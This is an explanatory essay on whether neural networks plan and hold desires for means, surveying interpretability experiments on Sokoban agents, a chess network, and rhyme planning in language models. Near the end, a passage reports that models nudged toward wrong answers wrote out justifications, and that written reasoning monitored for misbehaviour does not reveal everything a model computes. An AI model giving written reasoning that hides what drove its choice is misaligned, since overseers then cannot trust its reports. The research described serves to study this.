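A programmer can see that the bare policy never works out what a key is for. But many AI systems are neural networks, which contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers do. A network without a planning module may still have learned to derive means from ends, so researchers have to look inside it before they can say that it chooses means without deriving them.

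### Finding a plan inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. To look for a plan, researchers guess what the network might represent, such as which way it will next push a box. They record its activations over many runs and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the later action from the earlier activations. If the probe does much better than one trained only on the network's input, the network has probably computed something about what it will do.

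A probe's success in predicting future outputs is not enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always produces 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although producing that sequence takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses. So researchers then delete the activations that seem to represent a subgoal, strengthen them, or replace them with activations from a different run, and check whether the network's behavior changes to match.

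These interventions resemble the imagined case in which Jane's desire to take the exercise class changes while her ends and beliefs stay the same. But it is hard to know whether an intervention on a network has changed nothing else.

### Routes in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of what its moves do. Networks of this type solve more puzzles if they have to wait before moving, which suggests that they use the time to plan.

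The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The network built these routes gradually, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a short route with a longer one when a wall blocked the short one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate.

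Next they tested whether the routes guide the player. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers changed its activations to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to point it toward the long route. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size in random directions. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route.

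| Layer altered | Walking, targeted change | Walking, random change | Pushing, targeted change | Pushing, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

So this network does derive means, although nobody built it to. The planner also derives means, but it doesn't store the result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a similar Sokoban network stores its routes. They identified 59 channels (groups of activations) that hold the planned directions of the player and the boxes. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from what it had just seen, the share of puzzles it solved dropped by 57.6 percent. Erasing 37 of the 59 route channels lowered the share by 41.3 percent,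 compared with 10.5 percent for 37 other channels.

This is some evidence for the separate-state view, because the network stores information about the means and relies on it. But a stored route could be an intention, as David Chan would say, or a belief about how to reach the target. Taufeeque and colleagues think the route activations also resemble stored values, because an obstacle sends negative numbers back along a route and a stronger route suppresses a weaker one. But unlike the value learner's 9, these numbers don't shrink with distance, even though the player loses a little reward with each step. The network favors short routes because it extends every route a few squares at a time, so a short one reaches the box first.

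The experiment with long routes also seems to favor a separate state. The targets hadn't moved and the short route was still open, but the player took a route that served its end less well. As with Jane's exercise class, a loose connection between desire and belief couldn't easily explain this. However, marking the short route as one the player would never use may have given the network a false belief that the route was closed. In that case, the long route was the best means to its end, given its beliefs.

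Neither experiment shows that a network can keep a route after the route has lost its purpose. Bush and colleagues give examples in which walls appear or disappear during a puzzle and the network revises its route, so the stored route seems to track quite closely which moves would reach the goal. To look for a route that persists without its purpose, researchers could make one target worthless halfway through a puzzle and see how long the network kept the route to it.

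### What a capable agent must know

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the connections between the route channels encode how each move changes a position. The network had therefore learned part of a world model from reward alone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model.

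The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

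Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate what each action leads to. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often pushing a stiff door opens it. She gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by opening the door on at most three of its next ten pushes or by opening it on more than three, and has it indicate which it will attempt. A competent agent will usually attempt the likelier one. By changing the cutoff and noting where the agent switches, she can estimate the probability. If the true probability is P and her estimate is P̂, then

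|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the door opens half the time and the agent does at least 90 percent as well as the best possible agent, the error in the estimated probability depends on how many subgoals the agent can handle. The error is at most about 0.24 for goals with up to 11 subgoals, and about 0.07 for goals with up to 101. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

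The theorem bears on the belief about means that an instrumental desire is partly based on. An agent that can pursue many different goals over many steps must have information about which actions lead to which outcomes, even if nobody gave it a world model. The theorem doesn't apply to the bare policy, which has only one goal. It also doesn't apply to an agent that is competent only at goals about the immediate result of its next action, since Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices needn't reveal anything about the probabilities.

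But information we can extract from an agent's choices isn't necessarily a belief the agent uses. If a commuter always leaves home just in time for her train, wherever she is going, a neighbor could work out the timetable by watching her. The commuter may know the timetable, or she may only have a list of when to leave for each place. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. Their theorem also assumes the agent is given its goal from outside, so it provides no evidence about final desires.

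For an interpretationist, the theorem comes close to showing that capable agents have means-end beliefs. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states will still want to examine the agent's internal workings. The theorem doesn't show in either case whether the agent also has a separate desire for the means, so it doesn't favor either view of instrumental desires.

### A winning move that the network doesn't play

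*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero internally represents later moves as well as the next one. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. A network can also derive a good means and then fail to take it.

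Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, gave this network chess puzzles with one clearly winning move and worked out which move it would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead had worked, since the later moves of the winning line were present in the activations and affected the output. But 87.3 percent of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In 97.0 percent of the puzzles, another part of the network, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose.

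In one puzzle, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 percent, which fell to 1.0 percent when the researchers cut a single connection that carried the look-ahead. The network is a little like Korsgaard's example of someone who works out the means but feels no inclination to act. But because it had some tendency to play the winning move, it is closer to Jane on the evening when she wants to take the class but wants to play the piano more. That tendency also depended on the derivation, as the reductive view would predict, though a separate state that needed constant support from the derivation would behave in the same way.

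A learned preference for safe play seems to have outweighed the winning move. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The network presumably learned to play safely because doing so usually helps a player win, but in these puzzles it gets in the way of winning. Training also did not reward safety for its own sake. If these positions had come up in training, the procedure would have given the winning move an average weight of 93.1 percent.

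Defenders of the separate-state view could compare this preference to a stored desire for money that leads a man to take a miserable job. On the reductive view, it could be a habit, like an overtrained rat's lever-pressing, since there is no evidence that the network connects safety with winning. Either way, one network can work out some means each time and favor others because of a stored preference, so an observer who found only one of these processes could badly misjudge what the network would do.

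### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce text one small piece at a time, so one might expect them to choose a rhyme only at the end of a line of verse. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation and contrasts it with planning, in which the model settles on the rhyme in advance. Its example is an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, ran on their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit".

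Before the model started the second line, it already had activations for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed those for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. They also inserted activations for a chosen word into 25 other poems, and in 70 percent of them the model ended the line with that word, changing the rest of the line to lead up to it. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their method missed some.

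Ending with "rabbit" is a means to completing the rhyme, and the words before it are a means to ending with "rabbit". Removing "rabbit" as the middle step left the demand for a rhyme in place, and the model ended the line with a different rhyming word. So "rabbit" had its own representation, which separately affected what the model wrote. We would expect this on the separate-state view, though the representation lasted for only one line and could again be an intention rather than a desire.

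Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for this kind of planning. An inner representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later, and to prepare for it. The second condition matters more here because preparing for the word is taking a means to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to say "accountant" should write "an" next. In examples that called for "an", the largest model was right more than 80 percent of the time, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". Deleting the activations for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in models that had wrongly written "a".

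The same models did worse with couplets. Altering the rhyme at the end of the first line changed the larger models' rhyme in the second line in about 40 percent of cases, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original ones had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models often identify a rhyme early but rarely prepare for it. Planning increased with model size, and many current models are much larger, so these results are weak evidence about what the largest ones do.

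Even when a probe can read a coming rhyme from a model's activations, the model may not use those activations to produce the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. The change had almost no effect on any other model, because they still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

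Gemma-3-27B passes the rhyme to a separate representation and uses that, like the club with a treasurer. The other models use the original word each time they need the rhyme, like the club without one. Their couplets alone don't reveal which method each model uses. This supports Cox's view that the question is empirical and suggests that the answer may differ between models.

### Reasoning in writing and without it

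Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes "the door is locked, so I need the key" and then fetches the key, it has derived a means explicitly. The sentence stays in the text that the model reads at each later step. Researchers can delete the sentence, or tell the model that the door is now open, and see whether it still tries to get the key.

But the written reasoning may not be what led to the choice. *What's the plan?* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer and the models often wrote out reasons for it. The models must have been considering that answer before they wrote the reasons. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that reading a model's reasoning detects misbehavior better than watching only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more, but that even the most advanced models do not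 reveal everything. So a model may have derived a means that its written reasoning doesn't mention.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared GPT-OSS-20B's activations before and after it reasoned in writing about how to reach a goal in a grid. Their best decoder correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5 percent of the time from the activations before reasoning and 66.5 percent from those after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. But the decoder predicted longer routes better from the earlier activations. From these, it got the first five moves all correct 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing.

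This suggests that the model represents a rough route before it starts to write, and that writing helps it settle on the next step. But the researchers couldn't show that the model uses the route. In a preliminary test, they replaced activations with ones from grids where the player or the goal was in a different place. Doing this in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had read the route, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at certain other points. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model derives means without writing them out, and it doesn't favor either view of instrumental desires.

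Arghal and colleagues also gave the model grids with keys. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When there was no door, and so no use for the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. In these grids, 75 percent of its unhelpful moves took it toward the key. The effect was small, since fewer than 3 percent of its moves were unhelpful, and some of those would have gone toward the key by chance.

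The researchers suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. If so, going for the key resembles the bare policy's leftover tendency. It isn't a stray instrumental desire, because the model had no earlier reason to want this key. Alternatively, the model may have had an ordinary but mistaken means-end belief that the key would be useful. Its written reasoning in those 17 runs might help show which explanation is right, though a model that went for the key out of habit could also have made up a reason.

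### Whether a readable subgoal is a desire

Someone could accept all these findings and still deny that any of the networks wants a means. A chess commentator can have the winning move in mind without wanting either player to find it. A network's representation of "rabbit" might likewise be only a forecast of how the line will end. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that, in stories, information about a future event may reflect anticipation rather than planning.

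The interventions provide a partial reply. Changing the route inside the Sokoban network changed where the player went, and inserting a word into Claude changed how the line ended. These representations help to bring about what they represent, as desires do and mere forecasts do not. If a passenger expects the train to stop at the next station, for example, changing her expectation won't change where it stops.

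However, beliefs and intentions also affect what people do. A woman who comes to believe that the short road is closed will take the long one, without wanting anything new. To show that a representation is a desire, researchers would need to find more of a desire's effects. They could block the way to a subgoal and see whether the network looks for another, or check whether reaching the subgoal reinforces the steps that led there. The Sokoban network can reroute around walls, which is some evidence that it looks for another way to a subgoal, but it may be looking for another way to the target instead.

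Altering a subgoal also does not show how it depends on the end. To test that, researchers would have to change the end and see whether the subgoal persists, as in a devaluation test. Ma and Rui ran a test close to this on Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, replacing the activations for the last word of the first line usually changed the rhyme. After about the thirtieth layer, replacing them had much less effect, because the model had already passed the information to the line break and was using it from there. The representation at the line break could therefore persist when its source changed, as the separate-state view says a desire for a means can. But it may contain only the sound that the next line has to match, and not a word chosen to match it. In that case, the model has stored a copy of its end rather than a desire for a means.
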